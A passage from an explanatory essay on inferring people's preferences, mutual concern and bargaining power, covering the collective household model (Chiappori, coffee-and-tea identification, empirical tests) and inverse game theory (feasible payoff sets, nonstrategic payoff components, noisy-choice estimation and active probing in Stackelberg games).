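| Caring dictator | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| Equal partners | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 to 4 | 10 to 0 | 3.3 to 6.7 |

Between the selfish partners, person 1 gets more because person 1 is the stronger bargainer. The dictator could take everything but chooses to leave 4 for the other person. The equal partners have the same power, but only person 2 cares about the other.

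Once person 2 divides the units alone, the equal partners stand out, because person 2 gives away a third of the total. The selfish partners and the dictator's household still look the same, since person 2 keeps everything in both. Person 1 has to divide alone as well to show which of these two couples it is. The dictator's partner could also have had a b of 0.5 without changing the joint split, because a person with no power has no influence on it, however loving they are. So the observer needs both solo divisions, which give a and b if the units are comparable. The bargaining weight then follows from

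λ = (r − b)/(1 − b + r(1 − a)).

Asking the partners might be quicker, but someone who expects the answer to affect the next split has a reason to shade it.

The joint split alone rules out some values of a and b. If a were above 2/3, person 1 would give away more than 4 even with all the power. If b were above 1.5, person 2 would give person 1 more than 6 even with all the power. Any non-negative a and b within these limits fit the split, each pair with its own bargaining weight λ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If neither person cares about the partner more than about themselves, λ has to be at least 1/3.

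More divisions of the same kind wouldn't help the observer tell the three couples apart, since all three would split twenty units 12 to 8. A shift in power would help. As λ goes from 0 to 1, r goes from b to 1/a, a range that Browning and colleagues also derive. Suppose that person 2 gets a better job and the couple starts splitting 3 to 7. Then r is about 0.43, so b can't be more than about 0.43, which rules out the equal partners. The observer has to know that the two people's feelings and tastes have stayed the same, but doesn't need to know the new λ.

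Concern also limits bargaining. If a and b are both 0.8, person 1's share can only lie between 44% and 56%, whoever has the power. A more lopsided split would make both partners worse off, even the one with the larger share.

### Couples in household economics

Economists long used the unitary model, which treats a household as one person with one utility function. In papers from 1988 and 1992, Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the collective model instead. It gives husband and wife their own preferences and assumes only that their decisions are Pareto optimal, without specifying how the couple reaches them. With the usual concave utility functions, any Pareto optimal outcome maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with λ again as the weight.

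The weight can change with prices, wages and income. It can also change with distribution factors, which affect bargaining power but not tastes or the budget. Divorce law is an example, because it affects what each spouse could expect after leaving.

In Chiappori's original version, each spouse consumes leisure and a general consumption good privately. He showed that an observer who knows how much each spouse works at every combination of wages and other income can generally recover their preferences and how they share that income, up to an unknown constant. The observer can therefore tell how the sharing changes when a wage rises, but not how equal it is.

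Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, asked what an observer can learn from a group's total purchases without seeing who consumes what. In general, the preferences and the decision process are not identified. A proof in Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, an earlier version of the paper, uses a change in concern. Take two people who both enjoy everything the household buys, and subtract a small multiple ε of each one's utility from the other's:

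U1′ = U1 − ε·U2

U2′ = U2 − ε·U1

The new pair are slightly spiteful. Each original utility is a positively weighted sum of the two new ones, so anything better for both spiteful people would also be better for both original people. Every outcome that is Pareto optimal for the original pair is therefore Pareto optimal for the spiteful pair. The same purchases are consistent with either couple, but with different bargaining weights.

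Chiappori and Ekeland prove that if each member has at least one good that they do not consume, everything that matters for judging each person's welfare is "generically" identifiable, meaning in all but exceptional cases. In a couple, this condition means that each person has a good that only they consume. Suppose that only person 1 drinks coffee, and that coffee doesn't enter person 2's utility. Subtracting a bit of U1 from U2 would make person 2's utility depend on coffee, so the assumption excludes the spiteful version.

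The following example, simplified from one that Browning and colleagues take from Chiappori and Ekeland, shows how this works. Only person 1 drinks coffee and only person 2 drinks tea. Satisfaction is logarithmic in every good, so each person spends a fixed fraction of their own share of the money on their drink. In one year, the couple spends 12% of its budget on each drink. Many combinations of shares and preferences fit this spending. Person 1 might have half of the money and spend 24% of it on coffee, while person 2 does the same with tea. Or person 1 might have 60% of the money and spend 20% of it on coffee, while person 2 has 40% and spends 30% of it on tea.

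Then a new divorce law strengthens person 2's position, and the couple spends 10% on coffee and 15% on tea. Let k be the fraction of person 1's money that goes on coffee and t the fraction of person 2's money that goes on tea. Person 1's share of the budget is coffee spending divided by k, person 2's is tea spending divided by t, and the two shares must add up to 1 in both years:

0.12/k + 0.12/t = 1

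0.10/k + 0.15/t = 1

The only solution is k = 0.2 and t = 0.3. The observer can therefore infer, without ever seeing who got what, that Person 1's share was 60% in the first year and 50% in the second.

This depended on the law changing. A constant bargaining weight is one of the exceptional cases, even when there is a good that only one partner consumes. If the weight on each partner's interests never changes, the couple behaves like one person, and an observer can't separate the two sets of preferences.

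The inference also relied partly on the logarithmic formula for satisfaction. Chiappori and Ekeland assume no particular formula, and their result for privately consumed goods is weaker. An observer could find out who gains and who loses when prices or incomes change, but not exactly how the couple splits the money.

Even in the coffee example, the observer learns r but not λ, a or b. The selfish partners, the caring dictator and the equal partners could all have bought the same coffee and tea in the first year. Chiappori and Ekeland say that their model can be extended to people who care about each other, but don't discuss whether the caring can be identified. Cosaert and Lu object that studies using the collective model often assume that people would pay nothing to increase their spouse's consumption or leisure. If that assumption is wrong, some of what these studies attribute to bargaining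 power may be affection.

### Tests on spending data

The unitary model predicts Slutsky symmetry. Leaving aside the effect of being poorer, a £1 rise in the price of tea should change coffee purchases by the same amount as a £1 rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. The collective model allows couples to violate this, because a price change can also shift the bargaining weight. Since all the violations come from changes in that one number, the matrix of price responses must still be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one. Testing this requires data on at least five goods.

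According to a review by Browning and colleagues, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used Canadian spending data to test symmetry separately for single women, single men and couples without children. They did not reject symmetry for either group of single people. For couples, they strongly rejected symmetry but not the collective model's weaker prediction. Kapan (2009) reached similar conclusions in Turkey, where high inflation had produced large changes in relative prices, but could not reject the unitary model for traditional rural households.

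These results are better evidence against the unitary model than for the collective one, because powerful tests of the collective model are hard to devise. Data are also never complete, and *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* provides tests that work with a finite list of purchases and can use information on who consumed what. Browning and colleagues note that such methods can only narrow preferences and bargaining weights to a set of possibilities.

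Other researchers have looked for factors that shift power between spouses. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix (2002) studied working hours among American couples without children in which both spouses worked. Where women were scarcer or divorce laws favoured them more, wives worked less and husbands worked more. The researchers inferred that a rise of one percentage point in the sex ratio was worth more than $2,000 a year to the wife, about 5% of average household income, and that one extra point on a four-point index of divorce laws was worth about $4,300. If both factors work only through the bargaining weight, the ratio of their effects should be the same for the wife's hours as for the husband's, and the researchers could not reject this prediction. Divorce laws had no significant effect on single people's hours. These laws seem unlikely to change how fond spouses are of each other, so the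 results are fairly good evidence that power matters separately from concern.

A shift in power can also show whom each person cares about. When South Africa extended pensions to a large black population, Duflo (2003) found that a pension paid to a grandmother greatly improved the health of girls in the family. The same amount paid to a grandfather had no significant effect. A natural reading is that grandmothers put more weight on the girls than grandfathers do, and that the pension gave grandmothers more say.

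Estimates of how couples share their money vary widely:

- Using Canadian data on clothing, Browning and others (1994) found that the wife's share of spending rose by only 2.3 percentage points when her share of the couple's earnings went from 25% to 75%. They could estimate changes in the shares but not the level, which they set at one half for partners of the same age and earnings.
- Browning and Bonke (2009) had Danish households record whom each purchase was for. The wife's average share was close to a half, but a quarter of wives got less than 31% and a quarter got more than 68%.
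- Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel assumed that married people have the same tastes as single people, and put the Canadian wife's share at 65%.

The Canadian effect may be small because earnings do little for bargaining power, or because power shifts a lot but mutual concern keeps the split within a narrow range. With both concern weights at 0.8, even a complete reversal of power would move the split by only 11 points. Knowing exactly whom each purchase was for, as in Denmark, doesn't distinguish concern from power. A husband may buy his wife a coat because he wants her to have it or because she insisted.

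The 65% estimate depends on the assumption that marriage does not change tastes, which Browning and colleagues suggest relaxing. *It's complicated* (2026) develops a test of that assumption. In its model, the bargaining weight depends on both partners' preferences, so a difference between two couples may reflect tastes, bargaining power or both.

Concern and power are easier to tell apart in the case of children. If a child matters only because the parents care about it, the weight on the child's utility depends on the parents' two concern weights and the balance of power between them. Any shift in the household's priorities then comes from a change in that balance. A child with a say of its own adds a bargaining weight that can change independently, and this extra source of change can be detected in the household's purchases. Browning and colleagues report that two studies, one by Kapan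 and one by Dauphin and others (2009), found that children over 16 take part in decisions.

It is less clear whether couples' bargaining weights change over time. According to *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects* (2020), Lise and Yamada (2019) followed Japanese households for many years and found that the weights changed. But *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) tested a model with constant weights on household data and did not reject it. The Japanese result is more encouraging for someone trying to learn a couple's separate preferences.

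### Do couples bargain efficiently?

All of these methods for separating the partners' preferences assume that the outcome is Pareto optimal. Browning and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that spouses live close together for a long time. Spouses know each other's preferences, can see what the other does, and can reward cooperation and punish its absence.

This defence assumes that the partners already know what each other wants. Joan and Dan did not, and they chose French food when both would have preferred Thai. No value of λ makes that the best joint choice. An economist who assumed that their choice was Pareto optimal would wrongly conclude that at least one of them liked the French restaurant at least as much as the Thai one.

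Udry (1996) found direct evidence of waste in Burkina Faso, where farming households did not divide inputs efficiently among their crops. Custom reserved some crops for men and others for women, so a household could have produced more by moving inputs between men's and women's crops. Browning and colleagues call this the most convincing evidence against efficiency. They add that the threat of later punishment may not ensure efficiency in decisions that couples make only once or twice, such as moving to another city. Someone who gives up a career for the move can't be sure of compensation afterwards, because nobody can make a binding promise never to divorce.

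Some economists therefore use models in which each partner decides separately. *Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* extends the tests based on distribution factors to such households. Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues (2020) combine separate decisions with concern for each other in *Group Consumption with Caring Individuals*. Their model ranges from full cooperation to partners who neither cooperate nor care, and they measure how close a group comes to full cooperation.

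Concern can take the place of an agreement in such a model. Suppose an hour of heating costs £1 and is worth 70p to each of two people. A selfish person deciding alone wouldn't pay for it. Either person would pay if their concern weight were above 0.43, because 70p plus 0.43 times 70p is about £1. Two selfish people could also agree to split the bill. The house is warm in both cases, and someone who sees only the couple's total spending can't tell whether they care about each other or have made a deal.

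## What equilibrium play reveals about payoffs

The inference from coffee and tea assumed that the couple reached a Pareto optimal outcome together. When two partners act separately, an observer can assume instead that they are in a Nash equilibrium. The observer then looks for payoffs that would make the observed actions an equilibrium. Researchers call this inverse game theory.

Suppose Row plays r* and Column plays c*. Let U1(r, c) and U2(r, c) be their overall utilities when Row plays r and Column plays c, so that the payoffs already include any concern for each other. The observed pair is an equilibrium if

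U1(r*, c*) ≥ U1(r, c*) for every action r open to Row, and

U2(r*, c*) ≥ U2(r*, c) for every action c open to Column.

The payoff functions that satisfy these inequalities make up the feasible payoff set. If the players randomise, the same inequalities apply to their average payoffs.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that payoffs of zero everywhere fit any equilibrium, just as a reward of zero fits anything a single agent does. Column might also care only about what Row does. Column would then be indifferent between its own actions, so each of them would be a best response.

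The inequalities also leave most of the game's payoffs unconstrained. If each player has ten actions, the game has 200 payoffs. Seeing one pair of actions gives 18 inequalities, which involve only 20 of those payoffs, so the other 180 could be anything.

### Two hunters who always hunt stag

In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) apply this to the Stag Hunt. An observer who only ever sees both hunters hunting stag can conclude only that each does at least as well with stag as with hare while the other hunts stag. The table compares the Stag Hunt from earlier with two games that Freihaut and Ramponi give as examples, and all three fit the observations.

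| | Both hunt stag | Row stag, Column hare | Row hare, Column stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Stag Hunt | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Stag always best | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| New equilibria | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the earlier game, both hunting hare is a second equilibrium, and a hunter needs some confidence that the other will hunt stag before choosing it too. In the second game, stag is better whatever the other does, so a hunter doesn't need that confidence. In the third, both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium, but one hunting stag while the other hunts hare is an equilibrium.

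The new equilibria in the third game depend on ties, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 from hunting either stag or hare. An observer who knew that each hunter strictly preferred stag in that situation could rule out these equilibria. The observer still wouldn't know whether both hunting hare is an equilibrium, so couldn't predict what a hunter who came to expect the other to hunt hare would do.

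Mistakes of this kind do harm when someone uses the inferred payoffs to plan. Suppose an adviser concludes that two hunters are playing the third game, works out that (Stag, Hare) is an equilibrium, and recommends it to them. If they are actually playing the earlier Stag Hunt, the first hunter gets −1.2 and could gain 1.2 by switching to hare, while the second gets 0 and could gain 1 by switching to stag. Freihaut and Ramponi call the larger of these gains the Nash imitation gap and use it to measure how badly a recommendation fails.

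A single agent doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its optimal policies are all equally good. But different equilibria of one game can have very different payoffs, and an observer usually sees only one equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the inferred payoffs to fit every equilibrium of the true game. That would exclude both of their examples here, but it would mean finding all the equilibria, and finding even one is intractable in general. They instead model players as choosing noisily, which can make the equilibrium unique.

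### What Row's cooperation is worth to Column

Suppose now that an observer knows exactly how Column would respond to anything Row might do, and how strongly Column would prefer that response. Part of Column's payoff would still be missing. Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

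Column gains 0.5 by defecting, whether Row cooperates or not. Now subtract 1.5 from Column's payoff whenever Row cooperates:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, −0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Column still gains 0.5 by defecting in either row, so Column's behaviour doesn't change. But Row's cooperation was worth 1.5 to the original Column and is worth nothing to the altered one. If we had subtracted 3, Row's cooperation would harm Column, and Column would still behave the same way.

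Row needs to know this to decide whether to cooperate. Suppose Row puts a concern weight of 0.5 on Column's payoff. Cooperating costs Row 0.5 whatever Column does. It gives the original Column 1.5, which is worth 0.75 to Row, so Row should cooperate. It gives the altered Column nothing, so with that partner Row should defect. A selfish Row who wants to propose a deal needs the same information, because the original Column would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, while the altered Column would lose 0.5 by the change.

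Adding any function of Row's action to Column's payoff leaves Column's best responses unchanged. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if every change in a player's own action gains or loses that player the same amount in both games. Such games have the same equilibria. One of their examples is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to go out together but prefer different events. If one partner's payoff rises by 1 whenever the other picks a particular event, the equilibria don't change, but that partner gets more from the equilibrium in which both go to that event.

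Candogan and colleagues call the part of the payoffs that has no effect on behaviour the nonstrategic component. Column's nonstrategic component is the average of Column's payoffs over Column's own actions, calculated separately for each of Row's actions. In the original dilemma, this average is 1.25 when Row cooperates and −0.25 when Row defects. In the altered game, it is −0.25 in both cases. Subtracting these averages from Column's payoffs leaves −0.25 for cooperating and 0.25 for defecting in both games.

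When each player has two actions, the nonstrategic component accounts for four of the eight numbers that define the game. Of the other four, three belong to what Candogan and colleagues call the potential component, which reflects common interests, and one belongs to the harmonic component, which reflects conflict. Knowing the equilibria, or even the exact strength of every incentive, therefore leaves half of this game undetermined.

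The nonstrategic component of payoffs, which play doesn't reveal, can decide whether an equilibrium is good for the players. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only this component can turn any game into one where the Pareto optimal outcomes are exactly the equilibria in which nobody randomises. The result is useful only if the original game has such an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, subtracting 1.5 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates is enough. Mutual defection then gives both players 0, and no other outcome gives either of them more. Someone who watches two people repeatedly defect therefore can't tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or already have the best outcome available to them.

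Concern for a partner can also end up in the nonstrategic component. When Romeo and Juliet each choose only their own dinner, and ab is below 1, Romeo maximises v1. His concern for Juliet adds a term that depends only on what she eats, so an observer who sees only their dinners learns nothing about a.

Better predictions would not solve the problem. Real players often miss their best responses, so *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) scores candidate payoffs by the total amount the players could gain if each switched to a best response while the others stayed put. A score of zero means that the observed actions are an exact equilibrium under those payoffs. If Row and Column both cooperate in the dilemma, each could gain 0.5 by defecting, so the score is 1, the same as in the altered game. Shrinking all the payoffs towards zero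 also lowers the score, so Feik and colleagues fix the scale, for instance by requiring non-negative parameters that add up to one. They note that a model can still predict perfectly with the wrong parameters, and they treat prediction as the natural measure of success. That is reasonable for forecasting Column's behaviour, but doing Column a favour also requires the right parameters.

### When the game continues

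Column's behaviour can reveal what Row's cooperation is worth to Column if that behaviour affects what Row does later. Suppose the two play the dilemma repeatedly, and Row copies Column's last move. Cooperating today lowers Column's payoff by 0.5 and makes Row cooperate tomorrow. Row's cooperation is worth 1.5 to the original Column, so the original Column does better by cooperating if a unit of payoff tomorrow counts for more than a third of a unit today. The altered Column gains nothing from Row's cooperation, so it always defects. If Column keeps cooperating, an observer who knows that cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 0.5 can rule out the altered version.

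Continued defection is harder to interpret, because Column may be impatient or may not have realised that Row is copying. The test also depends on Row responding to Column, since both versions of Column would defect if Row cooperated unconditionally.

In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study this problem for firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. Any part of a firm's payoff that doesn't vary with its own action cancels out when the firm compares its current options, so it can affect the firm's choice only through that choice's effect on the future. They assume that the observer knows how much the firm discounts the future, and they find two further obstacles.

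Suppose a firm receives a bonus in each state of the market but has to pay in advance for the next state's bonus, at its expected discounted value. The later bonuses and payments cancel on average, leaving only the first bonus, which the firm can no longer affect. The firm therefore behaves as if the scheme didn't exist, so an observer can't tell from its behavior whether its payoffs include the scheme. If the payoffs can take any form, an observer trying to infer them needs to see the firm under at least two different sets of rules for how actions change the state of the market.

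The second obstacle is that an observer who sees only a few different rival policies learns only averages of the firm's payoffs over the rival's actions. A payoff that is high when the rival enters and low when it stays out can then look the same as one that doesn't depend on the rival. With M states, B possible rival actions and no restrictions on the payoffs, the observer needs at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) different rival policies, rounded up, which is three when there are two states and two actions.

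The three policies could in principle be almost identical, with the rival entering 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time, but the payoffs would then be very hard to measure. If a payoff depends on one rival at a time, a tenth of the variation in the rival's behaviour requires about a hundred times as much data for the same precision. Liu and Lin illustrate this with 2,204 quarterly observations of American and Southwest Airlines on 241 routes where both appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, leaving few without it for comparison. Even for the best-measured effect of the rival, the range of plausible values is about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to the same width would take about 35 times as much information.

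With enough variation of both kinds, the only unknown left is a constant that is the same in every state and for every action. It affects how well off a player is overall but not whether the other player's action helps, so someone who wants to help doesn't need to know it.

### How many observations it takes

Even learning the feasible set can be difficult. Barbara and colleagues consider an observer who sees two players' actions many times but doesn't know the probability that each player chooses each action. In their simplest example, each player has two actions, as the two researchers in the assurance game do. Column always works on problem C. Row may always work on C too, or may work on D one time in a thousand.

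In an exact equilibrium, a player randomises only between actions that are equally good. When Column works on C, the first Row must find C at least as good as D, and possibly much better, while the second Row must find them equally good. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the first Row could get 1 from C and −1 from D. To make these payoffs equal, at least one of them would have to change by 1 or more. So the two feasible sets are far apart, although the two Rows behave almost identically.

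There is about a 61% chance that the second Row would never choose D in 500 observations. The observer would need about 3,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing D at least once. Seeing an even rarer action would take more, and no fixed number is enough for every case. Barbara and colleagues conclude that the feasible set cannot, in general, be learned from exact equilibrium play.

The problem becomes manageable if every action that a player ever uses has at least some minimum probability, π_min. Let n be the number of actions each player has, ε the largest acceptable error in any payoff and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of observations needed in the worst case is then

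log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use at all. The second is the number needed to estimate how often they use them, and it quadruples when ε is halved. An estimate counts as accurate if every payoff table in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa. The observer can achieve this rate simply by counting how often each player takes each action and returning all the payoffs for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium. No method can do substantially better.

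Allowing small mistakes also helps. Suppose players may fall short of a best response by up to α on average. If Row chooses D once in a thousand times and loses 2 each time, the average loss is only 0.002. With α at 0.01, Row's rare choice of D no longer forces the two payoffs to be equal. The set can then be learned without a minimum probability, but for small ε the number of observations grows in proportion to (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α), so halving α doubles the data required.

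However long the observer watches, both versions of Column in the prisoner's dilemma stay in the set.

Many earlier methods avoid the ambiguity by choosing a single payoff function, either by assuming its form or by applying a rule such as maximum entropy. Barbara and colleagues argue for estimating the whole set and choosing later. The observer can then add new information as it arrives, or pick a different representative for a different purpose, without starting again. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to noisy players who explore too few of their actions, constructing a set that contains all the feasible payoffs with high probability.

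For a would-be cooperator, the main advantage of recovering the whole set of feasible payoffs is that it shows what the data leave open. Given the same evidence, an algorithm that returned only the original dilemma would lead Row to cooperate, and one that returned only the altered game would lead Row not to. But the whole set doesn't determine what Row should do either. Any action Row takes to help is harmful under some feasible payoffs, because whatever Column does is consistent with caring only about Row's action and disliking the one Row chose. Row has to judge which payoffs are plausible or find another kind of evidence.

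### Assumptions that narrow the set

One such judgement is that the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Another is that payoffs are separable, so each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on Row's action and a part that depends only on Column's. Freihaut and Ramponi show that if both judgements are correct, and the players choose noisily in a known way, an observer can recover the payoffs up to a constant.

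The inference relies mostly on the zero-sum assumption. Row's choices reveal how much Row gains from one action over another, and in a zero-sum game Column must lose exactly that amount, so the observer learns how Row's action affects Column by watching Row.

Separability alone would not distinguish the two versions of Column, because both have separable payoffs. In the original dilemma, Column gets 1.5 if Row cooperates and loses 0.5 by cooperating. In the altered game, Column gets 0 whatever Row does and still loses 0.5 by cooperating. The assumption also excludes many of the situations in which partners most need to understand each other, including the Stag Hunt and the assurance game, because with separable payoffs a player's best action never depends on what the other does.

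If partners can both gain from cooperating, their game is not zero-sum, because no outcome of a zero-sum game is better for both players than another. Assuming identical payoffs would be just as informative as assuming a zero-sum game, because Row's action would then be worth the same to Column as to Row. This assumption may suit a machine whose only aim is to serve one person, but it is wrong for most pairs with separate interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 0.5. An observer who assumed a zero-sum game would infer that it raises Column's payoff by 0.5, and one who assumed identical payoffs would infer that it lowers Column's payoff by 0.5. It actually raises the original Column's payoff by 1.5.

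Symmetry is a more plausible assumption for two people in similar positions. It doesn't help an outside observer with the dilemma, because subtracting 1.5 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates produces another symmetric game with the same behaviour. But Row knows what Column's cooperation is worth to Row, and could assume that Column values Row's cooperation equally. If Joan and Dan had each assumed that the other shared their tastes, they would have gone to the Thai restaurant they both preferred. In the assurance game, though, the same assumption would lead Row to believe that Column is as happy for them both to work on D as on C, when Column gets 0 if they both work on D and 1 if they both work on C.

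## Estimating payoffs from noisy choices and by probing

A player who always gives a best response reveals which action is better, but not by how much. If the player sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them less often when they lose more payoff, an observer can infer the loss from how often the player makes each mistake.

Under the noisy choice rule, Column chooses action b with a probability proportional to exp(η × Ū(b)), where Ū(b) is Column's average payoff from b, given how often Row plays each action. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

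log(probability of b1 / probability of b2) = η × (Ū(b1) − Ū(b2)).

In the prisoner's dilemma of the last section, Column gains 0.5 by defecting. If η is 1, Column defects about 62% of the time. An observer who knows η but not the payoffs can count the defections and take the logarithm of 0.62/0.38 to estimate the gain at roughly 0.5. However, the altered Column, to whom Row's cooperation is worth nothing, also defects 62% of the time, so the observer can't tell from these noisy choices how much Row's cooperation is worth to Column.

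Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, write the general case as a linear system. Suppose that Column's payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the outcome, such as money earned or time spent, and that the observer wants to find the list of weights ω. Then

Φω = y/η.

Each row of the table Φ holds the differences between the average features of one of Column's other actions and those of b1. The list y holds the logarithms of the corresponding frequency ratios. The observer estimates the frequencies by counting, fills in Φ and y, and solves for ω.

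The system has a single solution exactly when Φ has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. If Column has n actions, there are only n − 1 equations, so a single solution requires d to be at most n − 1. Without features to link the payoffs, each payoff needs its own weight. In a game where each player has ten actions, Column then has 100 unknown payoffs, and watching the responses to one policy of Row's gives only nine equations.

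### High stakes or high consistency

So far the observer has known η. If η is unknown, the observer also can't separate it from the scale of the payoffs, because Column's choices depend only on the product of the two. A Column who defects 62% of the time may be a careful player (η = 1) who gains 0.5 by defecting, or a careless one (η = 0.1) who gains 5.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with this in zero-sum games between two equally consistent players. They assume that the length of the list of true weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is known, and set it to 1. Their method solves the linear system by least squares, which gives η times the weights. Because the true weights have length 1, the length of this solution is η, and dividing by it gives the weights. For example, if the solution is (1.5, 2), then η is 2.5 and the weights are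 0.6 and 0.8.

The method works if and only if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. In simulated games with ten actions each, five features and a true η of 0.5, Virk and colleagues compared it with a standard method that takes η as given. Each method had 10,000 observations:

| Method | Assumed η | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | none | 0.12 |
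| Standard | 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard | 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The errors in the last two rows arise because an observer who assumes twice the true η finds weights half as large as the true ones, and one who assumes half the true η finds weights twice as large. The normalised method slightly beat the standard method with the correct η, presumably because it was given the true length of the weights.

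In practice, nobody knows that length either, so the method replaces one assumption with another. This does little harm if the observer only wants to know which features matter most. If the true length is 5 and the observer assumes 1, every weight comes out five times too small and η five times too large, but the ratios between the weights are still right. Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true one, and the error in these ratios stayed low. But setting the length to 1 doesn't show how any of Column's gains compare with Row's, which Row still needs to know if he cares about Column.

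### Two partners who respond alike

Even if η is known, observing the partner's choices under only one of Row's policies may not reveal enough about the partner's payoffs. Suppose η is 1, Row chooses between a1 and a2, and the partner chooses between b1 and b2. Partner P gains 1 by choosing b1 instead of b2, whatever Row does. Partner Q gains 3 from the same choice if Row plays a1 and loses 1 if Row plays a2.

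| | Gain from b1 if Row plays a1 | Gain from b1 if Row plays a2 | Chooses b1 when Row mixes evenly | Chooses b1 when Row always plays a1 | Chooses b1 when Row always plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Q | 3 | −1 | 73% | 95% | 27% |

If Row mixes evenly, Q's average gain from b1 is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the same as P's. The observer learns only that the two gains add up to 2, which is one equation in two unknowns, so the rank condition fails. If Row then always plays a2, the observer learns the second gain from the responses and can subtract it from 2 to get the first.

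The second policy works quickly. Suppose Row starts with even odds between P and Q. While Row plays a2, each b1 multiplies the odds in favour of P by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each b2 does the same for Q. It takes about six rounds on average for one response to occur three more times than the other, which brings the odds to about 20 to 1. With the even mix, the odds would not change.

Whether Row needs to know the difference depends on what Row wants. Suppose Row gets 1 whenever the partner chooses b1, minus 0.1 whenever Row plays a1. With P, Row should always play a2, which gives 0.73 on average. With Q, Row should always play a1, which gives 0.85 on average after subtracting the 0.1. If Row mistakes Q for P, Row plays a2 and gets 0.27, losing 0.58 compared with the best policy. If Row mistakes P for Q, Row loses only 0.1. If Row thinks Q's first gain is 2 when it is 3, Row still plays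 a1 and loses nothing.

Bergerault and colleagues therefore judge estimated payoffs by what happens when someone acts on them. In their setting, a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower who knows the policy responds to it. The leader finds the best policy against the estimated follower and uses it on the real one. The Stackelberg sub-optimality is how much less the leader earns this way than with the best policy against the real follower. Their criterion, strategic identifiability, requires only that the data allow this loss to become small, even if many different payoffs still fit.

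### Why unlimited data can fail

Strategic identifiability requires less than finding the exact payoffs, but observing a single policy may not be enough to achieve it. Bergerault and colleagues prove this by constructing a pair of partners for any policy the observer watches.

Let p be the probability that Row plays a1 under that policy. The first partner gains 1 − p from b1 when Row plays a1, and loses p from it when Row plays a2. The second partner's gains and losses are the other way round. Against the observed policy, the first partner's average gain from b1 is

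p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0,

and so is the second's. Both choose b1 half the time, and no amount of data will tell them apart.

If Row changes the probability of a1 to q, the first partner's average gain from b1 becomes q − p and the second's becomes p − q. Suppose Row gets 1 when the partner chooses b1 and 0 otherwise. Row should then always play a1 with the first partner and always play a2 with the second. If p is 0.5 and η is 1, the partner chooses b1 62% of the time when Row plays the right action and 38% when Row plays the wrong one. If Row keeps the even mix, the partner chooses b1 50% of the time, so Row's average payoff is 0.12 below the best possible with either partner.

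Whatever Row does, the losses with the two partners add up to about 0.24, so at least one of them is 0.12 or more. An algorithm whose only data are responses to the even mix gets the same data from both partners, so it recommends the same policies with the same probabilities. It therefore can't guarantee a better than even chance of a loss below 0.12 whichever partner Row has. Bergerault and colleagues derive a limit that holds for every observed policy and depends only on η. For η = 1, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of at most 0.077 with a probability above one half.

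This shows that watching can fail, but not that it usually does. Watching the responses to one policy is enough when that policy satisfies the rank condition.

### Choosing what to try next

The leader can solve this problem by varying its policy on purpose. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm begins with a warm-up, in which the leader tries a planned mix of actions to get a rough estimate. In every later round, the leader finds the weights that make all the responses so far most likely. It then finds the policy that would add the most information to the existing data, commits to that policy, and records one response. After the last round, it uses the best policy under the final estimate.

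The algorithm uses Fisher information to measure how much a policy would add. A policy scores highly if the response is hard to predict and depends on weights that are still uncertain. Q chooses b1 95% of the time against a1 and 27% of the time against a2, so Q's response to a2 is harder to predict. One response to a2 carries about four times as much information about Q's gain under a2 as one response to a1 carries about the gain under a1. To learn both gains equally well, Row would have to play a1 about four times as often as a2.

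After K rounds following the warm-up, the leader's loss is very likely to be at most of the order of d/√K times the largest payoff the leader could get, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that every method has an average loss of at least

(1/44) × √(d/K)

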